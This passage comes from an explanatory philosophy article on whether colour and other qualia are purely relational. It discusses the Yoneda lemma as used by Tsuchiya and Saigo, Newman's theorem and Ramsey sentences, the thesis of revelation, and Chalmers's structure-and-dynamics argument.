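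Two objects are *isomorphic* if there is an arrow from each to the other and these arrows cancel out, so that going there and back is the same as staying put. The theorem that Tsuchiya and Saigo draw from the lemma is

A ≅ B if and only if Hom(A, –) ≅ Hom(B, –)

where ≅ means "is isomorphic to" and Hom(A, –) stands for all the arrows from A to every object, including A itself. In other words, A and B are isomorphic exactly when we can match the arrows from A with the arrows from B, destination by destination, in a way that respects how arrows combine.

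The surprising half is that matching arrows are enough to make the objects isomorphic. The matching pairs the identity arrow of A with an arrow between A and B, and the identity arrow of B with an arrow in the opposite direction. Because the matching respects combination, these two arrows undo each other, so A and B are isomorphic.

*Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) describes the Yoneda lemma as knowing a thing by its relationships. In the category of sets, these relationships are functions, which assign a member of one set to every member of another. If we know only a set X's functions to and from other sets, we can still count its members, because each function from a one-member set to X picks out one member of X. If there are three such functions, X has three members, but we can't tell whether they are apples or planets, because all sets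 with three members are isomorphic. The functions determine X "up to isomorphism", which for sets means they determine only how many members it has.

### What the lemma takes for granted

Near-indistinguishability is not really suitable as an arrow because it doesn't combine properly. If 20 barely noticeable steps lead from red to orange, each shade is nearly indistinguishable from the next, but combining the arrows would make red nearly indistinguishable from orange. Tsuchiya and Saigo therefore recommend a version of the theory with degrees of similarity, in which the lemma still holds.

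The proof is short if we measure the degrees as distances. Suppose every colour is as far from *a* as it is from *b*. This includes *b* itself, which is at distance zero from *b*, so *b* is also at distance zero from *a*, and the two are the same colour. In the invented ratings of red, orange, yellow and blue, no two colours have the same row of numbers, so no two are the same colour.

A row of distances identifies red only because we know which colour each column stands for. On an evenly spaced ring of red, yellow, green and blue, every colour is one step from two others and two steps from the third. The Yoneda lemma doesn't imply that red and green are the same, since red is at distance zero from red and green is not. But telling them apart this way requires us to have already identified red. Relations can identify one colour if we know which colours the others are, but structuralists need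 relations to identify all the colours at once.

The lemma also compares objects within a single category. If Ann's experiences form one category and Ben's another, the lemma doesn't imply that her red is like his, even if the categories have exactly the same structure. We would first need arrows between her experiences and his, and nobody can compare the two directly.

More basically, the lemma can't count against intrinsic qualia because it holds in every category, whatever the objects are. Apples and planets, for example, have many features that functions between sets don't capture. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* explains that researchers who describe experience as a category abstract away the internal details of the objects. This method can't show that qualities have no inner nature, because it sets that nature aside from the start. Isomorphic qualities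 are the same in every respect only if the arrows capture everything about them, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Tsuchiya and Saigo describe their approach as neutral about metaphysics, and its best uses are empirical. Red at the centre of the visual field is hard to compare directly with red at the edge, but one can compare each with many other colours. They also apply the theorem to an illusion in which two identical grey squares on a shadowed checkerboard look different, and predict that the squares will look the same once their relations to everything around them match. When they painted some of the surrounding squares white, the two greys looked the same to Saigo and much more alike to Tsuchiya, who could still tell them apart. They concede that the theorem yields no surprises when there is at most one arrow between any two objects, as in this example.

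They go further and conjecture that the essence of a colour experience lies in its relations to other colours. Their evidence is that they know of no patient who lost red but kept the other colours, whereas brain damage can remove all colour from part of the visual field. This pattern fits structuralism, but it would also fit intrinsic qualia if the cells that process different colours lie too close together for damage to affect only one colour.

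Tsuchiya and Saigo quote a critic who imagines an unfamiliar creature called Karl. Karl finds one shape more like a second than like a third, so one of his three experiences is more like another than like the remaining one. This doesn't tell us whether they are experiences of red, green or a smell. Tsuchiya and Saigo reply that a whole collection of relations would. If we know only the pattern of these relations, Newman's theorem is a reason to doubt this, however large the collection.

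### Newman's theorem

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected to Russell that any collection of things "can be organised so as to have the structure W", provided it has the right number of members.

The proof relies on the mathematical definition of a relation as a set of ordered pairs. "Taller than", for example, is the set of all pairs in which the first person is taller than the second. Given any structure and any collection with the same number of members, we can pair its members one-to-one with the items in the structure, and say that two members are related whenever their partners are. The resulting pairs form a relation with exactly the same pattern as the original. The same method works for any number of relations and for infinite collections.

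Suppose the structure is a ring with four places, each linked to the next, and the collection consists of the qualities red, yellow, green and blue. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the qualities to the places. Turning the ring or flipping it over doesn't change which qualities are neighbours, so each arrangement of neighbours is counted 4 × 2 = 8 times. So there are 24 ÷ 8 = 3 different rings.

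| Quality opposite red | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|
| Green | red–yellow, yellow–green, green–blue, blue–red |
| Yellow | red–green, green–yellow, yellow–blue, blue–red |
| Blue | red–yellow, yellow–blue, blue–green, green–red |

Only the ring with green opposite red matches how the colors look, since red looks more like yellow and blue than like green. But each ring is a list of pairs, and all three lists exist. If the claim is only that there is a relation in which these qualities form a ring, any of the three makes it true. There are also 12 relations in which they form a line. Four smells, or Ann's four grandparents, can form the same rings and lines.

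This differs from the problem of inverted colours, which arises only if colour space has a symmetry. Newman's theorem also applies to an asymmetric space, because we can impose an asymmetric pattern on any collection of the right size. Adding relations helped structuralists rule out inversions, but it doesn't help here, because we can impose the added relations in the same way.

### Ramsey sentences

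Philosophers often put Newman's point in terms of *Ramsey sentences*, which take their name from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose that a theory T uses the terms P₁, …, Pₘ for things we can't observe and Q₁, …, Qₙ for things we can. Its Ramsey sentence is

∃X₁ … ∃Xₘ T(X₁, …, Xₘ, Q₁, …, Qₙ)

where ∃ means "there is". Instead of naming the unobservable things, the sentence claims only that there are *some* things that play their roles, a device that David Lewis later used to argue that we can't know the intrinsic properties of matter. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, reports a theorem about when such a sentence is true. The theory must have the right observable consequences, and there must be the right number of unobservable things. Nothing else is required.

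A small theory of colour might be that similarity links red with yellow, yellow with green, green with blue and blue with red, and no other pair. If we replace both "similarity" and the colour words with variables, we get the claim that some relation links four qualities in a ring, which is true of any four qualities. If we kept some observable terms, such as those for the ratings people give, the sentence would still have content, but only about ratings.

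This also explains the problem with the usual standard for a structure of experience, which Kleiner and Ludwig found too permissive. The standard ties the items in the structure to features of experience but doesn't constrain the relations between them, so the claim that experience has a certain structure is only a claim about the number of features. Kleiner thinks this undermines metaphysical structuralism, epistemic structuralism, and any theory that assigns a structure to experience without a way to interpret that structure. He thinks the problem is worse for creatures that can't tell us which experiences they mean.

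Structuralists can answer that they meant a specific relation, such as similarity, but it is hard to specify that relation without going beyond structure. The three rings have the same pattern, so no description of a pattern can tell them apart, and any reply to Newman must bring in something else. This need not refute metaphysical structuralism, which denies that qualities have a nature beyond their relations but doesn't deny that the relations themselves have a nature. The view would fail, however, if the reply brought back intrinsic qualia.

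### Which relations count?

Russell soon conceded. In April 1928 he wrote to Newman that he "had not really intended to say what in fact I did say", namely that we know nothing about the physical world except its structure. He had always assumed that perceptions and physical events could occur together in space and time, and that people can perceive this relation. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a "not" is missing from the letter as we have it, so historians may have misread how Russell saw the challenge.

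Lyre makes a similar argument about the brain. If something touches your arm in two places, one after the other, the touches activate separate nerve fibres in the same order. The brain therefore receives something of their actual arrangement in space and time, even though the nerves don't pass on the nature of the mechanical force. Lyre adds that the senses overlap. Someone can feel a sugar cube on the tongue while tasting its sweetness, or feel a deep bass note in the stomach while hearing it, so tastes and sounds also acquire links to places and times.

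This reply relies on the nature of spatial and temporal relations, so it goes beyond pure pattern. It doesn't bring in intrinsic qualia, and Lyre says that fixing the nature of the relations still determines the things they relate only up to isomorphism. But it addresses how the brain can represent the outside world, not what makes experiences similar. The similarity between red and orange is not a distance in space or an interval in time, and knowing where on the tongue something tastes sweet doesn't tell us what makes sweet more like one taste than another. Without an account of similarity itself, the reply can't pick out one of the three rings.

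Carnap's solution was to count only *natural* relations, and Kleiner reports that Chalmers accepts it for consciousness. "Natural" has the same sense here as in Langton and Lewis's definition of "intrinsic". The ring with green opposite red is presumably natural, since it matches how alike the colours look, while the other two are arbitrary lists. Chalmers concludes that anyone who tries to construct the world from structure, as Carnap did, must start from something beyond logic.

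Kleiner objects that scientists may change their minds about what is natural, and that we may need non-structural language to separate natural relations from the rest. His deeper objection is that mathematical relations are ways of describing experience, not part of experience itself. If so, there may be no natural *mathematical* relation to find, and we still have to explain how the description connects with what people experience.

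Even if we set these objections aside, the restriction may not be narrow enough. Suppose that four sounds also form a ring under some natural relation. The claim that there are four qualities and a natural relation in which they form a ring is then true of both the colours and the sounds. Requiring a natural relation rules out arbitrary lists of pairs, but it doesn't specify which natural relation is meant. Structuralists could accept this and say that the two sets of qualities feel the same, but that is the result they were trying to avoid.

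### Relations that people experience

A more direct reply is that people know the relevant relation because they experience it. Someone who looks at red, orange and blue chips is aware that the red one is more like the orange one than the blue one. Philosophers call this direct awareness *acquaintance*. On this view, "similarity" gets its meaning from such cases, and the description of colour space is about that relation, not any other relation with the same pattern.

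This reply identifies the right ring more clearly than the others do. But it makes epistemic structuralism hard to defend, because people then know something about experience besides its structure, namely what similarity is like. Defenders of intrinsic qualia can also ask why people who are acquainted with the similarity between red and orange couldn't be acquainted with redness too. A structuralist needs a reason to treat the two differently. Music gives structuralists some support, since many listeners can recognise the interval between two notes without being able to identify either note. But they do hear both notes, and it is natural to say that they notice the interval by hearing them.

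Kleiner tries to specify the relation without pointing to any particular experience. He uses a condition he developed with Ludwig, that a relation belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes exactly when the relation does. He reaches it by strengthening a weaker requirement. We might require only that every relation in the structure has some corresponding feature of experience, such as the felt similarity of two shades. This is not automatically true, so it avoids Newman's theorem, but it doesn't connect the feature with the right relation. We might also require the feature and the relation to involve the same number of items. Similarity holds between two qualities, so it couldn't correspond to a relation among three. But all three rings consist of pairs, so this doesn't help choose between them.

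The full condition, that the two relations must survive exactly the same changes, does help. Suppose red and yellow patches lie side by side and look alike. If we replace the yellow patch with a green one, the likeness disappears, and so does the link between the patches in the ring that has green opposite red. If we instead replace red with yellow and yellow with green, both remain. The ring with yellow opposite red fails the test because it links red with green, which don't look alike. That ring still exists as a list of pairs, but felt similarity doesn't correspond to it.

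The test relies on a structure's symmetries, or automorphisms, which Kleiner admits are an imperfect guide to the structure. If three sounds are ordered by loudness as faint, medium, loud, the only symmetry of that order is the trivial one, which leaves every sound in place. The same is true of the order medium, faint, loud, so we can't work out from symmetries alone which order people hear. Kleiner suggests that better mathematics may solve this. He also argues that a single relation whose only symmetry is the trivial one can't belong to experience at all.

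That conclusion seems too strong, since "louder than" is surely something people hear. Kleiner's formal definition is less strict than his informal argument, because it considers the related items and not the whole structure. Replacing a faint and a medium sound with a medium and a loud one preserves "louder than", so the relation can satisfy the definition. The definition excludes only relations that no such change preserves. Kleiner also allows several relations together to remove all the non-trivial symmetries that each has separately. He has to allow this, because on his account structuralism requires every quality to have a unique place.

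Kleiner presents his condition as a challenge to Chalmers's claim that we need something beyond logic. The condition names no particular quality or relation, but it still relies on the words "phenomenal property" and on real changes in experience. If we replaced these with "some things" and "some changes", we could satisfy the condition by choosing suitable lists, and Newman's problem would return. Kleiner notes that a bare set of symmetries is open to the same objection as a bare relation. So Chalmers seems right that pure logic is not enough. But Kleiner adds felt relations, which are compatible with the claim that redness has no nature beyond its relations.

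### Does the problem support intrinsic qualia?

Hendren and colleagues suggest that the inner structure they ascribe to each quality answers Newman's objection, because it gives the relations among qualities a basis that isn't arbitrary. Kleiner, however, uses their theory, integrated information theory, as a prime example of the problem, because it assigns a mathematical structure to a system without saying which features of experience the parts of that structure stand for. Newman's theorem also applies to inner structures. If the inner structure of redness has 50 parts, any 50 things can have the same pattern. Hendren and colleagues can reply that the theory is about cause and effect, not just any relations that fit. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on the nature of the causal relations to block the objection, and it is still unclear how to translate those relations into felt ones.

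Others think only intrinsic qualities can solve the problem. William Seager, whom Kleiner quotes, finds it "very satisfying" that the argument for intrinsic natures supplies exactly what is needed to avoid Newman's objection. He has in mind Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington, who both suggested that consciousness might be the intrinsic nature of matter. Kleiner reports that Godehard Brüntrup also thinks Newman's problem shows that consciousness has intrinsic properties. Applied to colour, the idea would be that the ring with green opposite red is the real one because of what red, yellow, green and blue are each like.

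A defender of intrinsic qualia can solve the problem by claiming that each of the four qualities has its own feel and that these feels determine how similar the qualities are. The second claim is needed because, even if the qualities have feels, all three rings still exist as lists of pairs, and something must make one of them special. But a structuralist who takes felt similarity as basic can single out the same ring without appealing to intrinsic feels, so Newman's theorem does not support one view over the other.

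A defender of intrinsic qualia can still argue that resemblance always requires a shared intrinsic respect. If so, a structuralist who uses similarity to answer Newman has already accepted intrinsic qualia, and would do better to identify the ring by how easily a subject can tell the qualities apart.

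## Introspection: does having an experience reveal its nature?

Many defenders of intrinsic qualia think they can make their case from experience alone, without theorems or imaginary creatures. They look at a ripe tomato and notice that redness is a quality, not a position in a space. To turn this observation into an argument, they need the premise that introspection, the attention people pay to their own experience, shows the nature of the qualities it presents. Philosophers call this premise *revelation*.

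### What revelation claims

Mark Johnston introduced the name "revelation" in 1992 for the thesis that seeing an object's colour, such as canary yellow, fully reveals the nature of that colour. In the philosophy of mind, the thesis is about the qualities of experience instead. Stoljar (2006), in *The Argument from Revelation*, explains it by comparing an itch with a diamond. People can carry and recognise diamonds without knowing their chemical composition, which is surely essential to them. According to revelation, someone with an itch is in a position to know everything essential to it. Only inessential facts remain to be learned, such as whether someone else had a similar itch last week.

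In *Should a Materialist Believe in Qualia?* (1995), David Lewis used the name Identification Thesis for the claim that people know exactly what the qualia of their experiences are. He thought this claim was part of our ordinary conception of the mind, on which qualia also enable people to recognise and imagine experiences of the same type, produce responses such as pleasure and disgust, and lead people to judge that two colours nearly match or contrast. Lewis meant "know exactly" in a demanding sense, in which someone who has an experience with quality Q learns a property that Q necessarily has and that nothing else could have.

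In *Phenomenal Experience and the Thesis of Revelation*, Michelle Liu says that the knowledge revelation requires about a phenomenal property Q must have the form "Q is X", where X captures what Q essentially is, even if X is hard to put into words. Knowing about X under some other description is not enough. Someone who has never studied chemistry knows a good deal about H₂O, because they know about water, but they don't know that water *is* H₂O. The knowledge also has to come from the experience alone. People who see red may know that British pillar boxes cause such experiences, but they didn't learn that just by seeing red.

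Revelation can be full or partial. In the workshop handout *Lewis On Revelation*, Stoljar (2005) states the full version, on which having an experience puts a person in a position to know *every* essential property of it. On the partial version, the person can know at least one essential property, but perhaps not all. Stoljar also notes that "essential" can mean either merely necessary or part of what the thing is. In Kit Fine's example, Socrates necessarily belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates, but belonging to that set is not part of what it is to be Socrates.

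### From revelation to intrinsic qualia

With the full version, the argument is short:

1. Someone who sees red is in a position to know everything essential to redness.
2. They are not in a position to know, from seeing red, that redness consists in a place among other qualities.
3. Therefore redness does not consist in such a place.

Philosophers more often use this pattern of argument against physicalism. Lewis reasoned that if pain were essentially the firing of certain nerve fibres, revelation would imply that anyone in pain could know this without studying the brain. He also concluded that if revelation is true and people notice no structure in a quality, it has none, because people wouldn't know exactly what a quality was if it had a hidden "grain". This would also count against the hidden inner structure that Hendren and colleagues attribute to redness.

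Partial revelation doesn't support the same argument, because the relations could belong to the part of redness that stays hidden. A defender of intrinsic qualia who accepts only partial revelation has to claim that experience presents redness as non-relational, which is stronger than claiming that redness doesn't seem relational. Similarly, a coin can fail to look magnetic without looking non-magnetic. If experience does present redness as non-relational, partial revelation is enough to refute metaphysical structuralism.

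Stoljar points out that full revelation would refute physicalism, but also the theories that experiences are thoughts in the mind of God or arrangements of pumpkins, since nobody can discover either by having an itch. It would also rule out almost any other theory that explains experience in terms of something else. Someone who uses full revelation against structuralism therefore has to treat qualities as basic and inexplicable.

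### Broi's argument

Antonin Broi, in *Revelation and Phenomenal Relations* (2020), argues that revelation faces a problem even with relations that both sides accept, such as orange resembling yellow or one sound being louder than another. Broi takes such relations to be *internal*, meaning that they hold because of what the related qualities essentially are. Location in the visual field is not internal, since a red patch could move from left to right and stay just as red.

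A relation between qualities X and Y is internal if it holds because X has some feature F and Y has some feature G, where F is essential to X and G is essential to Y. If revelation is true, someone experiencing X is in a position to know F. Broi argues that no good candidate for F fits what people find in experience.

On one view, qualities resemble each other because they share a part. Orange resembles red because both contain some reddishness. This has some appeal for mixed colours, but brightness and loudness need a different treatment. For these, Broi borrows a model from the philosophy of mass. A mass of 10 grams contains every smaller mass, and it shares more of these with a mass of 9 grams than with one of 5. Similarly, a bright colour would contain every lower degree of brightness. But someone looking at an evenly bright patch isn't aware of dimmer brightnesses within it. The model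 also implies that the experience presents all the lower degrees and none of the higher ones, and nobody notices any such difference.

Structuralists hold that the phenomenal character of an experience is a position in a quality space. Broi argues that knowing a colour's position involves knowing the space around it, since a brightness of 85 per cent means nothing without a scale. Revelation, the thesis that having an experience reveals its nature, then implies that one experience of red gives access to all the other colours. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman, whom Broi quotes, rejected this idea because it means that "to see one color is, in a sense, to see them all". If all the senses share a single space, a glimpse of red would even give access to smells.

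One could also say that F is a feature of redness alone, that G is a feature of orange alone, and that it is a brute fact that F and G make the two similar. This view is compatible with Revelation, because experience can present F without any hint of other qualities. Broi objects that the view leaves the similarity unexplained. Such a brute fact also seems like it could have been otherwise, but one colour doesn't just happen to be brighter than another.

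Broi concludes that we should give up revelation. He thinks the problem is general, because he finds it hard to see how anything could explain the similarities between qualities unless each one's nature already contained its relations to the others. He admits that this step is controversial, and defenders of intrinsic qualia have good reason to resist it. On his own definition, an internal relation between F and G depends on both. Someone who has seen only red knows F but not G, so it isn't surprising that they know nothing about the similarity. In the same way, you can know Ann's height without knowing that she is taller than Ben.

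The comparison with heights is only partly helpful. Once we know both heights, we can explain why Ann is taller, because her height includes Ben's plus a few centimetres. Someone who knows both red and orange can see that they are alike but can't explain why in this way. The defender still has to accept the similarity as a brute fact, but one that is obvious to anyone who has seen both colours.

### Someone who has only ever seen red

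Suppose Nora's only colour experience has been of one shade of red. Under revelation, we can assume she has ideal attention and intelligence. Could she know from that experience alone that red is closer to orange than to green? She has no words for orange or green, so the question is whether she could work out that red has a yellower neighbour and that some other colour is much further away.

If Nora could learn red's place among the colours just by seeing red, structuralists could still hold that having an experience reveals its nature. But on their view the relations are all there is to each colour, so she could also know what orange and green are like before seeing them. This is hard to believe, even if David Hume was right that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade, because that person has the neighbouring shades to work from. The answer is worse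 for defenders of intrinsic qualia, since seeing red would then seem to present relations they say are no part of redness. They could reply that Nora infers the relations from red's own feel, as we can calculate a triangle's angles from its sides, but nobody knows how the inference would go.

It is more plausible that Nora couldn't know. Structuralists would then have to deny full revelation, because she would be experiencing red without being in a position to know what makes it red. Fink and colleagues accept something like this, since they say a person who experienced only one colour couldn't know which colour it was. But Nora seems to learn something about what her experience is like just by having it, and structuralists have to say what she learns if it isn't the nature of redness.

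Defenders of revelation can agree that Nora couldn't know that red is closer to orange than to green, but only if "essential" means more than "necessary". Red necessarily has this property, so if revelation covered every necessary property, Nora's ignorance would show that revelation is false. Defenders must therefore say that closeness to orange is like Socrates's membership of the set containing only him, necessary to redness but not part of what it is. They also can't use Lewis's definition, on which the essence of redness is any property that it necessarily has and nothing else could have. If red has a unique place in the space of colours, having that place meets this definition, even if redness also has its own feel.

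The test is therefore a problem only for structuralists who accept full revelation. The answer is less clear if Nora has only ever seen orange, because she might be able to tell that it is a mixture and so learn something about red and yellow. Broi reports that philosophers disagree about whether seeing orange really presents red.

### Reference without essence

Stoljar thinks revelation combines two claims that we should separate. The first is that anyone who has an experience understands, at least for that moment, what it is. The second is that understanding what an experience is means knowing its essence. He finds the first claim fairly plausible, but understanding something doesn't generally require knowing its essence. People can understand what a diamond is, for example, without knowing that it is made of carbon. Some cases may be different. Lewis suggested that revelation might be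 true of parthood, so that anyone who understands what it is for one thing to be part of another knows everything essential to that relation. But someone who thinks pain is like parthood in this respect, and not like diamonds, needs an argument.

Because so many philosophers found revelation obvious, Lewis believed it was part of common sense. Stoljar doubts this. It is common sense that foxes feel pain, and perhaps that they understand what pain is while they feel it, but surely not that they are in a position to know its essence.

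Even if having an experience doesn't reveal its nature, people can still think about the experience by attending to it. Nora can think "this quality" and refer to redness, whatever redness turns out to be. Lewis compared this to knowing of a certain man, Fred, that he is a burglar without being able to identify him as Fred. A structuralist can say that the quality Nora picks out is in fact a position in a quality space, although she doesn't know it under that description.

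Lewis gave up revelation because he was a materialist. He concluded that nothing fills all four of the roles that common sense gives to qualia, but that physical properties fill every role except revelation and so come close enough to be called qualia. Structuralists can make a similar compromise, which should suit them because one of the remaining roles is to produce judgements of similarity.

Robert Adams thought Lewis gave up too much. In his reply, *Qualia* (1995), he describes going to see Warner Sallman's *Head of Christ*, a painting he knew from many reproductions and didn't much like. He went mainly because he was curious what it looked like. He says he wanted to know what the qualities of his experience were like, "not just how I am related to them". He adds that this knowledge comes before any description he could give and makes the description possible.

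Adams's example is a good objection to the idea that knowing what an experience is like consists only of abilities, such as recognising the painting later. It is less effective against structuralism, which concerns how qualities relate to one another, not how a person relates to them. Someone who knows the reproductions may learn from the original that its browns are warmer or its light softer, but these are comparisons. To use the example against structuralism, Adams would have to show that he learned something beyond such comparisons.

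### Could introspection be wrong?

The replies so far allow that introspection is accurate but incomplete. Derk Pereboom's *qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis* goes further: introspection may represent experiences as having qualitative natures that they don't have, much as vision may represent a tomato's surface as having a colour unlike anything really there. Pereboom uses the hypothesis to defend physicalism, though Adams (2013), who is less optimistic about physicalism, notes that Pereboom aims to develop "open possibilities". A structuralist could adapt the hypothesis to say that introspection represents redness as a simple quality, complete in itself, when redness is really a place among other qualities. This would explain the illusion that Austen Clark describes.

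Pereboom's hypothesis might also explain why revelation seems true. In *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation* (2020), Liu considers both this explanation and the possibility that revelation seems true because it is true. If introspection would make people equally convinced of revelation in either case, their conviction is weak evidence for it.

The structuralist has to explain why people would mistake the relational character of an experience for a simple quality when they introspect. It might be useful to recognise red without keeping track of its relations, as people recognise a friend without noticing the distance between the friend's eyes. That would explain why they don't notice the relations, but not why a simple quality seems to be there instead.

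Defenders of intrinsic qualia reply that introspection can't be wrong in this way, because how an experience seems is how it is. Joseph Levine's *On Leaving Out What It's Like* attributes the idea to Saul Kripke. Something could feel hot without being hot, but nothing could feel like pain without being pain. If the same is true of colour, an experience that seems to have a simple red quality really has one. On this view, the distinction between appearance and reality makes sense only for external objects, and Pereboom's hypothesis mistakenly applies it to experience.

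Kripke's point is convincing about whether a quality is present, but it is less clear that it extends to the quality's nature. A structuralist can agree that whatever feels red is an experience of red, and still deny that feeling red shows what redness consists in. How an experience "seems" can also mean either what it is like, which leaves no room for mistake, or what people judge when they attend to it, which can be wrong. Philosophers who disagree about whether orange contains red have all seen orange, so unless their experiences differ, some of them are mistaken about it.

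Broi distinguishes misinterpreting an experience from failing to notice something in it. People who argue about orange are interpreting something that they all experience. He uses the distinction against structuralists who accept revelation, who would have to say that a whole quality space is present when someone sees red, although nobody notices any trace of it. Structuralists who reject revelation can avoid this problem by denying that the space is present in the experience.

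Some believers in intrinsic qualia must also hold that introspection misses a great deal. Panpsychists think that consciousness is present in the basic constituents of matter, and many of them hold that human experience consists of trillions of simpler experiences, which nobody notices. Roelofs (2020), in *Are Constitutive Panpsychists Hoist by their Own Petard?*, suggests that people are aware of these only as a mass, not individually. A structuralist might likewise say that people are aware of the relations that make up redness only together, as a single quality. Panpsychists can answer that many feels blurred together are still a feel, whereas it is hard to see how relations could blur into a feel.

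## The argument that physics gives only structure and dynamics

Another route to intrinsic qualia starts from physics instead of introspection. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knows exactly how ammonia molecules are built. Broad thought the archangel still couldn't work out what ammonia smells like. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, treats Broad as a forerunner and gives a general argument for the same conclusion:

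1. A physical description of the world gives only its structure and dynamics.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. Therefore we can't deduce truths about consciousness from a physical description of the world.

*Structure* includes the arrangement of particles, fields and waves in space and time. It also includes the possible states of properties such as mass and charge, which physicists represent with numbers or more abstract mathematics and define partly by their effects on other states. *Dynamics* is the way all this changes over time according to laws. Two electrons, for example, repel each other with a force of

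F = kq²/r²

where k is a constant, q is the charge of each electron and r is the distance between them. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter, and dividing the force by an electron's mass gives its acceleration. Charge enters the calculation only as a quantity that helps determine how things move.

The argument concerns what we can deduce, so concluding that consciousness isn't physical takes a further step. Many materialists accept that the deduction is impossible but still think that experiences are brain states, just as water is H₂O although nobody could discover this by reflecting on the word "water". Chalmers replies that someone with a complete physical description of the world *could* deduce that water is H₂O, by finding out which substance behaves as water does. By contrast, he argues, if an experience of red is a brain state, nothing more basic explains why. He thinks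 that elsewhere only fundamental laws of nature lack a more basic explanation.

### Mary's room

Frank Jackson's Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, and Jackson concluded in 1982 that the physical facts are not all the facts. Chalmers mentions a similar real scientist, Knut Nordby, who studied the physiology of colour vision but could not see colour because his retinas had no cones.

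Jackson's Mary is a problem for physicalists, who think the facts about the brain settle everything about experience. In Chalmers's structural version, she also knows the mathematical structure of the experience. This is a problem for structuralists too, because she knows the relations that are supposed to make up phenomenal character and still doesn't know what the experience is like.

Two replies to the argument about Mary are common. One is that Mary gains only an ability, such as recognising or imagining red. The other is that she learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that a note is 440 hertz and then hears it. A structuralist can use either reply to accept that Mary changes when she leaves the room but deny that she discovers a fact her books left out.

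### Do physicists describe only structure?

Lewtas argues in *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness* (2014) that scientists can describe only structure and dynamics. They learn about things only through the effects those things have on their senses and instruments, so their data concern only tendencies to produce effects. If they postulate something unobserved to explain the data, they have to define it by the effects it would have, or it would explain nothing. An electron, as physicists describe it, is therefore a bundle of tendencies.

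Future physics might describe more than structure and dynamics. Stoljar, in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, defends the possibility that an ideal physics will describe properties different in kind from any that physicists now know, and that consciousness depends on them. He names this view after Thomas Nagel, who thought that understanding the mind would take entirely new intellectual tools. Chalmers answers that physicists introduce new properties to explain phenomena that they already describe in terms of structure and dynamics. Relativity and quantum mechanics changed physics enormously, but they added only more structure and new laws. This is a good reason to expect the same of future theories, although it doesn't guarantee it.

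In *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, Mărăşoiu (2020) accepts that the argument is valid but denies that all physical truths are purely structural. His examples are everyday objects, not those of theoretical physics. For instance, part of our everyday idea of a heavy suitcase may be how it feels to lift one. But if everyday physical truths go beyond structure only because they already involve experience, a physicalist can't use them to explain experience.

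The word "space" raises a similar difficulty. In later work, Chalmers calls a description structural if it is equivalent to a Ramsey sentence that uses only the terms of space and time, laws, mathematics and logic. But he has also suggested that "space" refers, roughly, to whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. Stoljar points out that these two ideas conflict, because if "this is square" means that something has the property that normally causes experiences of squareness, then a truth about shape is partly about consciousness.

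In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers replies that our everyday concepts of space and mass may involve experience, but the concepts in physics don't. He defines *mass\** as the property that plays the role of mass in the laws of physics, for example by resisting acceleration. Mass and mass\* are the same property, but we can understand "mass\*" without thinking of how anything feels. If we replace "mass", "space" and "time" with terms like this, we can state the argument without mentioning experience.

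Stoljar thinks that a description of only structure and dynamics would leave out some physical truths. If you knew every truth about the universe before life began, but only in the form "there is a thing with some property, and a law connects this property with another", you wouldn't know that a volcano had erupted at a certain place and time. This resembles Newman's objection, except that the description now includes laws. Chalmers observes that many philosophers of physics accept that physical truths concern only structure and dynamics.

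The argument may not need to assume that physics is purely structural, because Chalmers now thinks that the fundamental gap is between truths about structure and truths about experience, whichever truths count as physical. Alter and Pereboom also argue that we can reformulate the argument without that assumption. Someone who hopes to find more than structure in physics would then have given up the structuralist aim of explaining consciousness by structure alone.

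### What follows from structure?

If a structural truth is simply a truth about relations, then structural truths can entail truths that are not structural. Stoljar points out that the relations between points in space can determine the shape of a region. If each of four points is 1 metre from two of the others and about 1.41 metres from the remaining one, they are the corners of a square, and being square is a property of one figure, not a relation between figures.

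Derk Pereboom's version of the argument avoids this problem by distinguishing two kinds of intrinsic property. A *comparatively intrinsic* property, such as being square, is one a thing has in itself but only because of how its parts are related. An *absolutely intrinsic* property is one a thing has in itself and not because of relations among its parts. Pereboom counts every truth as structural unless it is about an absolutely intrinsic property, so the truth that the figure is square is structural and no longer a counterexample.

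Other counterexamples depend on how we introduce a word. Roelofs (2018), in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, imagines that a certain shape belongs mostly to happy tortoises, and that we name it "the T-shape". Suppose that things with the T-shape in some other possible world are of the same kind as the things that mostly have it here. Then that world contains happy tortoises. We seem to have deduced happiness from a truth about shapes, but the deduction works only because the premise compares the other world with ours. Roelofs therefore claims only that structural truths about a world, by themselves, never entail truths about consciousness in that world. He uses this restriction to answer Stoljar's objection about space.

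Chalmers relies mainly on how explanation works in the sciences. Facts about atoms can entail surprising facts about chemistry and living things, but these too are facts about complex structures and how they behave. Someone might try to get from structure to experience by saying that a brain represents red things because of its structure, and that representing them in the right way is what it takes to experience red. Chalmers thinks this uses "represents" in two senses. If it means responding suitably to red things, the brain's structure entails that it represents them, but this doesn't guarantee an experience. If it means having an experience as of something red, the structure doesn't entail that the brain represents red things.

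### Are truths about experience structural?

Structuralists reject the remaining premise of Chalmers's argument, that some truths about experience are not structural. Some truths about experience are plainly relational, such as the truth that one pain is more intense than another, but the argument does not require every such truth to be non-structural. In Pereboom's terms, the question is whether qualities like redness are absolutely intrinsic.

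Pereboom once argued that phenomenal properties are absolutely intrinsic, because introspection presents them as simple and, according to the thesis of revelation, shows their whole nature. Stoljar reports that Pereboom no longer endorses this argument. Stoljar himself thinks it is an open question whether the way velvet feels is absolutely intrinsic, and that nobody can settle it just by touching velvet and attending to the feeling.

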